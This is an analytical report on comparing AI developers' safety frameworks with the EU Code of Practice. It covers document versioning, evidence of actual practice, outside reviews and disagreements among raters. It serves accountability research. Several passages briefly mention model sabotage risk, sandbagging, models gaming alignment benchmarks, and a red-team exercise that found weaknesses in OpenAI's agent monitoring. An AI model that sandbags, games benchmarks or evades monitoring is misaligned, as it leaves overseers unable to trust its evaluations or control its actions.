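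A version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected punctuation, but two changes in Meta's version 1.1 were material. One narrowed the framework's scope from models that match or exceed the most advanced ones to only those that exceed them. Two analysts could therefore both cite "Meta, version 1.1" correctly and disagree about which models it covers. Analysts usually guard against this by saving the file and publishing its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that almost certainly changes if even one character does.

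Saving a copy also protects against a developer withdrawing a document. Anthropic has issued four versions of its compliance framework, but when Zhu collected the documents, only the latest was available on the company's portal. Without the old files, a reader cannot check the changelog's description of what Anthropic changed, including in the March 2026 revision that introduced the tiers for manipulation.

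Zhu's results suggest that reading only the changelog and regrading the rows it mentions would miss many changes, although it would save a lot of work. For eight revisions with a published account of the changes, Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn of each material change. The companies left out 30 per cent of the changes. For another 34 per cent, they named the commitment or its general type but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction.

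Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The split between the two figures is also unreliable. In an earlier round of coding, the share of changes that the companies had left out was 53 per cent, not 30. But the combined share only moved from 67 to 64 per cent, so the practical conclusion still seems sound. An analyst who updates a crosswalk has to compare the full texts. A redline, which marks every edit, makes this much easier. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of the RSP, but not for the large one from version 2.2 to 3.0.

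### What a crosswalk should record

Another analyst can repeat a comparison only if each row identifies the texts it is based on. The table below lists what to record, using OpenAI's lack of a tier for harmful manipulation as an example.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the Code and exact provision | Final text of 10 July 2025, Measure 4.1, point (1)(a) |
| Company document and date | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
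| Saved copy | File name, download date and hash |
| Place in the document | Section 2.4, page 9 |
| Exact passage | "remains exploratory due to its nascency" |
| Origin of the wording | OpenAI's own |
| Other documents searched | Preparedness Framework, version 2: no tier for manipulation |
| Documents not admitted, and why | System cards, because tiers belong in the Framework |
| Documents not available | The full Safety & Security Framework, which goes to the AI Office |
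| Cut-off date | The last day on which the analyst checked for a newer version |

The entries on other documents matter most when the result is "no match", because the reader then has no quotation to check and needs to know where the analyst looked. When a company issues a new version, the analyst should add a new row and keep the old one as evidence of any change in the company's position.

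## What a match in text shows about practice

A carefully recorded row in a crosswalk shows that a company published certain words on a certain date. Most people who consult a crosswalk want to know whether the company's models are safe enough, and the row is far from enough evidence to determine that.

### From words to acceptable risk

Suppose a company promises to run classifiers (programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out) to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The promise matches part of the Code's Measure 5.1. Getting from there to acceptable risk takes four steps:

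1. The company has written that it will run the classifiers.
2. It runs them, on all the traffic it said it would.
3. They work well, even against people who try to get around them.
4. With the classifiers working, the remaining risk is acceptable.

A crosswalk supplies evidence for the first step only. The second requires checking logs and deployment records or talking to the engineers. The third requires attacks by skilled testers and figures on how many harmful requests get through. The fourth requires an argument as well as test results, because a filter that stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests might be enough against amateurs but far too weak against a patient group that needs only one good answer. The company has to estimate who might try to misuse its model, what they could use instead, and how much harm would follow.

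Modest doubts about each step can combine into a large doubt about the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst is certain about the text, 90 per cent confident that the company runs the classifiers, 70 per cent confident that they work if it does, and 80 per cent confident that they keep the risk acceptable if they work. The chance that the classifiers keep the risk acceptable is then only about 50 per cent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504).

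That is different from the probability that the risk is acceptable, because the risk may be low for reasons unrelated to the policy. For example, the model may be too weak to help anyone build a weapon. The classifiers could then fail completely without anyone being harmed, so the absence of harm would be poor evidence that they work.

### When practice and text diverge

Stelling and colleagues, who scored only the frameworks, acknowledge that their scores can understate or overstate how well a company manages risk. A company that manages risk better than it discloses may score below one with weaker practices and a fuller document. However, they chose criteria that companies ought to document publicly, so they argue that a low score still means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

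This is a fair answer for a study of public commitments. It is weaker for a comparison with the Code, because the Code does not require companies to publish their full Frameworks. Finding "no match" in a company's published text is therefore weak evidence about what the company does.

A crosswalk makes the opposite error when it credits a company with a commitment the company didn't keep. SaferAI gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

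A second difficulty, also illustrated by Grok 4, is that the result of a check can depend on which version of a framework the analyst uses. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds, so checking the model against the final text would not show that it had exceeded them. Checking it against the draft would, but an analyst might hesitate to call this a breach, since a draft is not clearly a commitment. A check on adherence should therefore start from the document in force on the day of the release.

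Companies can also depart from their policies without knowing it. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The disclosure led Anthropic to raise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk, though the rating stayed at "low" or below. During those eleven months, an outsider who asked Anthropic about the classifiers could have received an honest but wrong answer.

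SaferAI's third caveat is that Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework describes a process and cannot tell whether the process is any good. A company could follow its framework perfectly and still set its capability thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model before release, or hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. The researchers write that an assessor would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work as intended to judge quality. Without independent audits, outsiders also can't tell whether a company does more or less than its framework describes.

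### How companies treated earlier promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 AI companies on how well they had acted on eight voluntary commitments. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety.

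The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the original text. It then looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and made 480 judgements.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

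The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

A company earned a point only if the search found enough documentation from the company itself, so the scores do not show that the companies kept about half their promises. News reports, leaks and outside analysis did not count. A zero could mean that the company did nothing, that it acted without publishing anything, or that the search missed the right page. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence.

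The low score on model weights is especially hard to interpret. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their defences against theft, and Wang and colleagues point out that this commitment is a poor fit for some signatories because they mostly don't develop models. Apple's low total also calls for some leniency, since Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts and did not verify them independently. If those accounts are accurate, 53 per cent is roughly a minimum for how much of the commitments the companies carried out, but if they are too flattering, the true figure could be lower. Wang and colleagues also caution that it is unclear whether the commitments changed what companies did.

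The study may not predict how companies will treat the Code, because the White House commitments had no monitoring mechanism or penalties. But an analyst could still apply its method by adding a column to a crosswalk for public evidence that the company has carried out each promise, with the date of that evidence. Wang and colleagues also recommend that whoever drafts a commitment specify what evidence would show that a company has fulfilled it, which would make the new column much easier to fill in.

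### Why the text still matters

Text is worth comparing even if nobody trusts the companies to follow it, partly because a written threshold sets a standard before anyone knows which test results will be convenient. Without xAI's draft, outsiders could not have pointed out that Grok 4 exceeded xAI's own thresholds.

The same case shows that this achieves little if a company can later drop the standard. Anthropic also changed one of its standards in 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. Announcing such a change is much better than making it silently, but a reader still needs both versions to see whether the new threshold is easier to meet. Vague wording also commits a company to very little. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they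 would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

When promises are in writing, people can also see when a company weakens them and argue about the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who objected that version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that the change was necessary for flexibility.

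Zhu found that companies' own accounts of their revisions leave out a lot, so it is easy to miss when a framework has been weakened. Even comparing the full texts won't show whether the company's practice changed along with its words. Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat without a changelog that gives reasons.

Liability is probably the strongest of these arguments for text. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and, according to Stelling and colleagues, provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. An analyst who records a framework's exact wording is therefore also recording what a regulator might enforce.

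It is uncertain how much difference this makes. A single fine of $1 million is small for a company that can afford to train a leading model, although several violations would cost more and the publicity might hurt. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has written only that it "may" pause a release, going ahead is hardly a violation.

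This gives companies an incentive to write less. If a company can lose money by breaking a precise promise but not by leaving it out, a cautious lawyer will delete the promise or change "will" to "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can create liability, but reply that this exposure is the accountability that frameworks exist to provide. They are right about the purpose, but it gives a company no reason to keep writing detailed commitments once its lawyers have noticed the exposure.

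Calvin calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and says that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployments (the company's own use of its models). According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how a developer manages risk in internal deployments. If Calvin is right, a company may be able to describe its approach to that risk without committing to it.

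But Anthropic also moved its security audit commitments from its voluntary policy to the compliance framework. A company that only wanted to limit its liability would more likely have left them in the voluntary policy. Amodei gives flexibility as the reason, and neither change proves that liability was the motive.

A law can limit this incentive by setting minimum contents, so that leaving them out is also a failure to comply. The Code does this in Measure 1.1, which lists what a Framework must contain. A company that follows the Code can still cut any detail beyond that minimum, and it can cut more from the public summary than from the version for the AI Office.

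### What the Code requires beyond the text

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to implement the processes and measures in their Frameworks. A company that writes a Framework but doesn't follow it has therefore departed from the Code, even if every row of a crosswalk is a full match.

Measure 1.3 comes closest to producing direct evidence of this. A company has to assess its Framework at least every 12 months after it places a model on the market. It has to do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. The assessment has two parts:

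- Adequacy: whether the processes and measures are appropriate for the risks, given how the company develops and releases its models now and expects to over the next 12 months.
- Adherence: any instances since the last assessment in which the company did not follow its Framework, the reasons for them, and what it needs to do to stay on course. If there is a risk of further lapses, the company has to make a plan to remedy them.

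If a signatory promised in its Framework to use certain classifiers and then found that they had been off for eleven months, the lapse would belong in the second part.

This evidence has limits. The company assesses itself, although Measure 8.1 calls for internal and, where appropriate, external assurance that its processes are adequate. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment, so the AI Office may have to ask for it. Companies also have an incentive to keep their Frameworks vague, because they will then have fewer instances of non-adherence to record. The adequacy part of the assessment should catch some of this, since a Framework too vague for staff to follow is unlikely to be appropriate for the risks.

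The Model Report contains much of the evidence for the third and fourth steps. Besides providing evaluation results and samples, a company has to describe the limitations of its safety mitigations and attach any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. It also has to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risks would no longer hold, which is particularly useful to a regulator.

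Besides the records of key decisions, Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after a model's release, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its formal powers to back such requests and to evaluate models itself. Testing a model can show whether its safeguards work, but the Commission needs the documents to check whether the right people approved its release.

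The public sees much less at every step.

| Step | What the AI Office can obtain | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises a measure | The unredacted Framework | A published policy or a summary |
| It carries out the measure | Records of key decisions; answers to formal requests | The company's own statements; occasional outside reviews |
| The measure works well | Evaluation results and samples; the Commission's own tests | Results the company chooses to publish; outside evaluators' findings |
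| The measure keeps risk acceptable | The full justification, including safety margins | A high-level summary or a redacted risk report |

Companies have the least control over the findings of outside evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A company's disclosure procedure cannot delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Because these evaluators test models, they can discover that a safeguard fails, but they usually cannot tell whether the company followed its internal procedures.

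### Reviews with inside information

A few outsiders have seen more than the public documents, and METR has published most of the examples. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used non-public evidence to examine whether two Claude models might sabotage work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this work to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise with deep access to OpenAI that uncovered several new weaknesses in how the company monitors its own AI agents.

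*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the review that bears most directly on the four steps. In that section, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about would probably be mitigated. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low as of July 2026.

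The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A match between Anthropic's safeguards and the Code does not confirm that the safeguards work, because the risk was low mostly for another reason. That reason will weaken as models improve, even if Anthropic's policy stays the same.

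The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read every public document would therefore have overestimated the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they too were judging a document, though a fuller one. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process.

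METR had broader access when it examined the risk that AI would automate research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

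*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant but not yet twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with all this, but gave readers much less idea of how close the figure was to two.

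A match in a crosswalk can show that a developer justified a conclusion without showing how strong the justification is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A crosswalk that checked only whether Anthropic had given a justification would still have recorded a match.

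Even with more access, an auditor could confirm that a company had run every test in its framework and still be unable to say whether the risk of losing control was acceptable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of safety policies before the underlying science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. An auditor could much more easily check whether the company published a promised model card, and could do so now.

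## Where analysts reached different verdicts, and why

Analysts can disagree even when they read only the published policies. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch have rated some of the same companies, and several of their results look incompatible. In most cases the analysts were answering different questions or reading different texts, but in a few they did disagree.

### Searching for unknown risks

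Stelling and colleagues of SaferAI score all twelve companies between 0 and 10 per cent on identifying unknown risks, and write that none commits to a process for finding new kinds of risk. Yet the Future of Life Institute's table of policies has two entries that look like such commitments. In one, Google DeepMind promises to "continue to assess whether there are other risk domains where severe risks may arise" and to update its approach "as appropriate". In the other, Meta holds workshops where experts identify new catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios, and then designs new assessments for them.

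The two organisations were checking for different things. SaferAI's heading is "Identification of Unknown Risks (Open-ended red teaming)", and the Future of Life Institute left out the words in brackets. The criteria under SaferAI's heading, which appear in the Institute's July 2025 table, concern the methods, time, model access and expertise of the people who probe a model, so even a good workshop doesn't meet them. The table also contains no grades, so an entry in it doesn't mean the Institute thought the passage adequate.

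SaferAI's score for DeepMind would probably still be low under a broader criterion. DeepMind promises to keep looking for risks but does not say who will do so, how or when, which roughly matches SaferAI's definition of a 10 per cent score. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that version 3.0 of its framework describes assessments that include "systematic risk identification", but the Institute found no formal method in the framework for choosing risk domains. The Institute adds that DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations to detect novel risks. This probably comes from a DeepMind blog post that the Institute links to below its table, which SaferAI would not have counted because it read only the frameworks.

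The disagreement about Meta is harder to reconcile. Stelling and colleagues write that no company explicitly states an intent to discover new categories of risk or offers an alternative to red-teaming. Meta's workshops for finding new catastrophic outcomes seem to show that intent and provide such an alternative. Unless Meta's wording is much weaker than the Institute's summary, SaferAI should have given Meta some credit.

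The Code treats the two subjects separately, so an analyst can avoid most of this dispute by using three rows.

| Requirement unit | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones (Measure 2.1) | Promised | Promised |
| Follows a structured process to do so (Measure 2.1) | No process described | Partial: workshops, then new assessments |
| Includes open-ended testing of the model (Measure 3.2) | Neither analyst cites any | Neither analyst cites any |

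Even the first row may understate what DeepMind does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* leaves risks outside its scope to Google's other responsibility practices, so a different document may cover some of the search for new risks.

### Whether xAI models risks

Stelling and colleagues rank xAI second for risk modelling, with a score of 31 per cent to Meta's 41 per cent. xAI sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and they call this account the leading practice in the industry. The Future of Life Institute describes the same five steps but objects that xAI "does not construct specific risk scenarios" from them.

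Both accounts of xAI's December 2025 framework are accurate. In it, xAI writes that its strategy against malicious use is to "identify critical steps in major risk scenarios" and put layers of safeguards around them. SaferAI quotes the same phrase. xAI can use these steps to decide where to block a user, and they also show part of the route to a weapon. But a scenario would normally specify more, such as whether the attacker is a trained biologist, which steps they could manage without the model, and how many people they could harm.

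The analysts disagree about how much a company must publish to count as having modelled a risk. SaferAI credits companies for publishing "concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways", and xAI qualifies because it publishes causal pathways. The Institute wanted scenarios as well. Meta satisfies both analysts because it publishes scenarios as well as outcomes. In one scenario, a model takes over a well-protected corporate network without human help, to demand a ransom or steal critical intellectual property, for much less than the attack would cost on the black market.

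The Code requires companies both to develop scenarios for each systemic risk (Measure 2.2) and to model the risks (Measure 3.3). In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos of SaferAI quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. xAI's five steps therefore partly match Measure 3.3, for CBRN only, and match Measure 2.2 little or not at all. Measure 3.3 also requires the modelling to be "state of the art", and xAI's steps do not meet that standard just by being the best of twelve policies.

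The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives a third, much harsher verdict on xAI's August 2025 policy, concluding that it reduces risk very little. This is compatible with SaferAI's 31 per cent, because a company can describe a route to a weapon carefully and still do little to block it. The post also gives more weight to misalignment than to misuse, which is the subject of the five steps.

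### One hundred deaths, or one hundred expected deaths

The two analysts also describe xAI's risk thresholds differently. The Future of Life Institute says xAI sets thresholds for "expected fatalities" and economic damage. Stelling and colleagues quote the threshold as "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack, and write that no company expresses its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

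An expected number of deaths is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths. A limit on expected deaths would state how much risk xAI accepts. But the words SaferAI quotes give only the size of an event that xAI wants to avoid, so a reader can't tell whether xAI would accept a one in a thousand chance of it or one in a million. Judging by those words, SaferAI is right, and the Institute's "expected" adds a probability that xAI didn't state.

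SaferAI's criteria had earlier produced a very different result for xAI. In a July 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute, xAI scored 75 per cent for having a risk tolerance that is at least partly quantitative and 50 per cent for having one that multiplies severity by probability. xAI replaced its draft policy the following month. The new policy may have dropped a probability that was in the draft, or SaferAI may have become stricter. Only comparing the two versions would show which.

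### Which policies cover all four risks

On 12 July 2025, two days after the Commission published the Code, Papadatos claimed in AI Frontiers that no company's framework comprehensively addressed all four specified systemic risks. For example, he said that Anthropic's policy left out manipulation and had no comprehensive approach to cyber offence, and that Meta's left out loss of control. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) supports his account of Meta's framework, which it says "focuses on the most critical risks" in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons.

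Stelling and colleagues later found that Google DeepMind was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of the domains they looked for. Papadatos co-wrote that study, so the different verdicts hardly reflect opposing schools of thought. In July, Papadatos could not have considered version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, which the company published on 22 September 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised that version for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment.

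His claim might still hold for version 3.0 because he wrote "comprehensively". SaferAI's fourth domain is machine learning research and development, which it treats as an example of a loss-of-control risk, but the Code's category is broader. DeepMind also has thresholds for misalignment, but no acceptance criteria for them. An analyst who checks only whether a policy mentions each risk will therefore count four risks, while one who looks for acceptance criteria for each, as Measure 4.1 requires, will find the coverage of loss of control incomplete.

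The article discloses that Papadatos had also given feedback on the Code, in a public process with more than 1,400 participants. That may have made him more willing to present the Code as an advance on company practice. But his stake in the Code is small, and readers can easily check his examples against the companies' policies.

#### Why OpenAI scored higher

SaferAI gives OpenAI 63 per cent and DeepMind 43 per cent for covering known risks, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for manipulation. Both scores appear to be averages of two equally weighted criteria, one for how well the policy covers known risks and the other for how well it explains what it leaves out. Neither score is itself one of the seven grades on SaferAI's scale.

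Most of the underlying grades can be worked out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining exclusions, so DeepMind must have 75 for coverage and 10 for explanation, which average 42.5. OpenAI's average equals the peer ceiling for the pair, so no company beat it on either criterion, and its grades must be 75 for coverage and 50 for explanation, or 100 and 25. In the first case, the entire 20-point gap between the companies comes from explaining exclusions. In the second, coverage accounts for 12.5 points of the gap.

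OpenAI scored at least as well as DeepMind on coverage, although it covers fewer of the Code's four risks. SaferAI's criterion measures coverage of risks in the research literature, and SaferAI credits OpenAI for dividing autonomy into several parts, such as sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do) and autonomous replication. Stelling and colleagues call these parts "tracked", but OpenAI uses that word for only three categories. The Institute's table lists one of the parts, long-range autonomy, among the research categories that OpenAI has set aside for further work. A comparison with the Code should give such a category less credit than one with thresholds.

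#### Separating the new version from the new grades

DeepMind's average for known risks rose by 25 points from the 18 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 table. Version 3.0 of its framework may not explain the rise, because OpenAI's average rose by 33 points, from 30 to 63, even though SaferAI probably scored the same version of OpenAI's policy both times. That policy dates from April 2025, and OpenAI had not replaced it by the time of the later study.

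OpenAI's score rose 33 points although its policy had not changed, so regrading alone could explain DeepMind's 25-point rise. Even with a fixed method, graders can judge the same passage differently the second time. The new version of DeepMind's policy explains why it now covers all four domains, but not why OpenAI leads. The change in DeepMind's score does not measure how much its policy improved.

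The coverage row is out of date. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was crediting Meta with provisions on loss of control, the risk Papadatos had found missing.

### Meta and Google DeepMind in three rankings

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch (2025) and the Institute rank DeepMind higher. SaferAI says this is because it scores only the commitments in frameworks, while the others also count research and model cards.

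Readers can test this for AI Lab Watch by multiplying each category's score in its 13 July 2025 scorecard by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind's points | Meta's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| The other four categories | 38% | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100% | 21.0 | 4.6 |

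The first two categories account for about 70 per cent of the gap. Companies score in them mostly by running evaluations, publishing safety research and helping outside researchers, none of which SaferAI's study counts. Most of Meta's score also comes from research. A forum post on the first version of Meta's policy, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticises it for "No details on risk assessment" but quotes the same catastrophic outcomes that helped Meta in SaferAI's study. SaferAI's explanation works well here.

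In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" in his scorecard and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025, so it could take little account of DeepMind's version 3.0.

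SaferAI's explanation works less well for the Institute, which grades safety frameworks as a separate domain using SaferAI's own indicators. If the difference came only from research and model cards, it should disappear in that domain. It disappeared in the first of three editions but not in the next two.

| Edition | Google DeepMind, frameworks only | Meta, frameworks only |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) | D+ | D+ |
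| Winter 2025 | C+ (2.45) | D+ (1.62) |
| Summer 2026 | C | C- |

DeepMind released version 3.0 between the first two editions. The winter reviewers liked its new risk domains and early-warning evaluations, but SaferAI lowered DeepMind's grades. DeepMind's score for risk analysis fell from 31 per cent in July 2025 to 21 per cent in the later study, and its score for governance fell from 16 per cent, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), to 11 per cent. Stricter grading probably explains some of this, because Anthropic and OpenAI lost 5 and 6 points on risk analysis without issuing new policies. But DeepMind lost 10, and SaferAI objects to discretionary wording in version 3.0, such as the statement that DeepMind "may" update its safety cases.

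The winter panel and SaferAI read the same revision but valued different parts of it. The panel rewarded DeepMind for covering more risks, while SaferAI's coverage criterion is worth only 5 per cent of the total and many of its other criteria depend on firm wording. The panel also judged the quality of Meta's thresholds. It welcomed their focus on outcomes but thought Meta had set the trigger for mitigation too high. SaferAI's criteria don't assess quality in this way, so a threshold in the wrong place can still score well. The two reviews applied different standards, and collecting more documents would not change that.

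SaferAI's own ranking of the pair is fragile too, and its scores are best read as about equal. DeepMind scores 27 per cent on risk treatment and Meta 20, so doubling the weight of that dimension would put DeepMind ahead overall, by 21.6 to 21.0. The study also gives two figures for Meta's risk analysis, 27 per cent in the results tables and 30 in the text. Using the higher figure would add almost a point to Meta's total, about as much as its current lead.

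SaferAI's grades for G42 cannot be cross-checked in this way, because neither AI Lab Watch nor the Institute rates G42. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework. G42 ranks above Meta because of governance, where it scores 38 per cent and Meta scores 15. Without that dimension, Meta would lead by about 23 per cent to 20. The grades may still be fair, because a company advised by the people who chose the criteria will tend to write a policy that meets them. The best first check on the ranking would be to have an outsider regrade G42's governance.

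### Do OpenAI's practices meet the Code?

The broadest disagreement is about whether companies meet the Code at all. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that companies' safety practices were "below the bar set by emerging standards", including the Code. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it said the document explains "how our safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements", including the Code.

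The verdicts do not directly contradict each other, because the Institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025, more than six months before OpenAI's new framework appeared. The Institute was also describing eight companies as a group, two of which had not signed the Seoul commitments to publish a framework, so its finding could hold even if one company were an exception.

The two sides also looked at different things. OpenAI described its own approach subject by subject without grading itself. The Institute's reviewers said companies still failed four basic requirements: independent oversight, transparent threat modelling, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for mitigation. But the reviewers had the Code only as background and did not go through the Measures one by one, so their finding is an expert impression of how far companies are from the Code.

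The Institute reports, as evidence of weak independent oversight, that OpenAI and three other companies restrict what external evaluators can publish before a model's release. This may be bad practice, but it does not by itself show that a company falls short of the Code, because Measure 3.5 allows a company to hold back independent evaluators' findings for up to 30 business days.

The Institute's criticism about measurable thresholds still partly applies, because OpenAI's new framework has no tier for harmful manipulation. The framework covers manipulation but does not meet Measure 4.1 for that risk, so OpenAI and an analyst can reach different verdicts on whether it "aligns" with the Code, depending on how strictly they read the word.

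The Future of Life Institute's next edition softened the general finding but did not withdraw it. It covered evidence up to 3 June 2026, six days after OpenAI's announcement. It reported that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these frameworks had "weak teeth". OpenAI's grade for frameworks stayed at C+. The reviewers' main complaint, that leadership can override OpenAI's safety advisers, concerns the older Preparedness Framework.

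Both sides also have a stake in how the public sees this. OpenAI signed the Code and published its framework a little over two months before the Commission gained the power to fine it, so it had a strong reason to describe its practices as aligned. Jessica Newman, one of the eight winter reviewers, contributes to the Code's plenaries, the large meetings where outsiders could comment on drafts. Her interest is a much weaker reason for caution than OpenAI's, because she was only one of the graders and the Institute says it chose the panel for its lack of conflicts of interest.

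### Reconciling two crosswalks

When two analysts compare the same company's policy with the Code and their tables differ, arguing about the totals is not useful until they know which rows differ and why. It is better to check that they used the same texts before comparing their judgements, because an apparent disagreement about strictness often arises from reading different documents.

1. **Measure the disagreement first.** The analysts calculate how often their grades agree, and kappa if they can, before they discuss anything. Afterwards the figure will be much higher and will say little about how reliable the original grading was.
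2. **Line up the rows.** Each row needs the same provision of the Code and, where it matters, the same risk. If one analyst has a single row for Measure 4.1 and the other has fifteen, the first has to split theirs and grade the pieces.
3. **Use one set of files.** A version number isn't enough. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) gives 3 February 2025 as the date of a text that the Institute dates to 14 July, and Meta is known to have changed the file without changing the label. Both analysts should regrade from the same saved copies, and agree on which kinds of document can support each unit.
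4. **Swap quotations.** One analyst may have found a passage that the other missed, as may have happened with Meta's workshops. Each then grades the row again with every admissible passage in view.
5. **Write down the test.** Each analyst states what the policy would have needed to contain for a full match. They compare both answers with the Code's wording and drop any condition that the Code does not impose. For xAI's five steps, this would show that one was asking about pathways and the other about scenarios.
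6. **Deal with interests.** If an analyst helped to write the policy or the requirement, a third person grades the affected rows without seeing the earlier grades.
7. **Keep what is left.** Where the Code or the policy supports two readings, the joint table shows both, and names whatever could decide between them, such as guidance from the AI Office or a clarification from the company.

The analysts should also count how many disagreements each step resolved. In an invented example, they disagree on 18 of 60 units. Using the same files settles six, swapping quotations settles five, and writing down the tests settles another five, leaving two unresolved. Eleven of the 18 disagreements then came from the texts they had read and seven from judgement, so sharing files and quotations at the start would help their next comparison more than refining the definitions.

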